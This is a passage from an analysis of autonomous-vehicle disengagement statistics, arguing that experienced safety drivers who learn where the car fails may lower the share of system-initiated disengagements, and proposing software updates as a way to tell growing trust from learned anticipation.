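Experience could also lower the system share. An operator who has driven the same route for months may know that the car brakes late behind buses or drifts at a particular junction, and may take over before the system reacts. In the invented example, an operator who acts first in 35 of the 40 detectable situations and 55 of the other 60 would produce 90 human-initiated disengagements and 5 system-initiated ones. Both the operator and the system would miss the remaining 5 situations, half as many as with the wary operator. The system share would be about 5%, less than half the wary operator's.

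Dunn and colleagues summarise two studies of Tesla drivers that support this. In a 2018 interview study by Lin and co-authors, drivers did other things while the automation was on, but said they had learned which situations were safe and kept a margin for error. Early results from MIT's recordings of Autopilot users, published by Fridman and co-authors in 2019, showed that drivers stayed alert and, in difficult situations, either acted in advance or responded immediately. The interviews rely on self-reports, and the MIT results cover only a subset of the study's data.

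Such an operator may trust the car more than ever on an empty freeway and not at all near the junction, and so take over less often in total but earlier when they do. Sinha and colleagues raised a similar possibility for Waymo, whose drivers may have learned to recognise when the system was about to disengage. A single trust score would not show this, because it averages over situations in which the operator's expectations differ.

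Software updates could help separate growing trust from learned anticipation, because an update that changes where the car fails makes some of a driver's knowledge of its failures obsolete. If learned anticipation is the stronger effect, the system share should fall the longer a driver uses one version and rise again after an update that moves the errors to new places. If trust is the stronger effect, the share should rise the longer a driver uses one version and fall after an update that introduces visible errors, because drivers would become wary and start taking over sooner.
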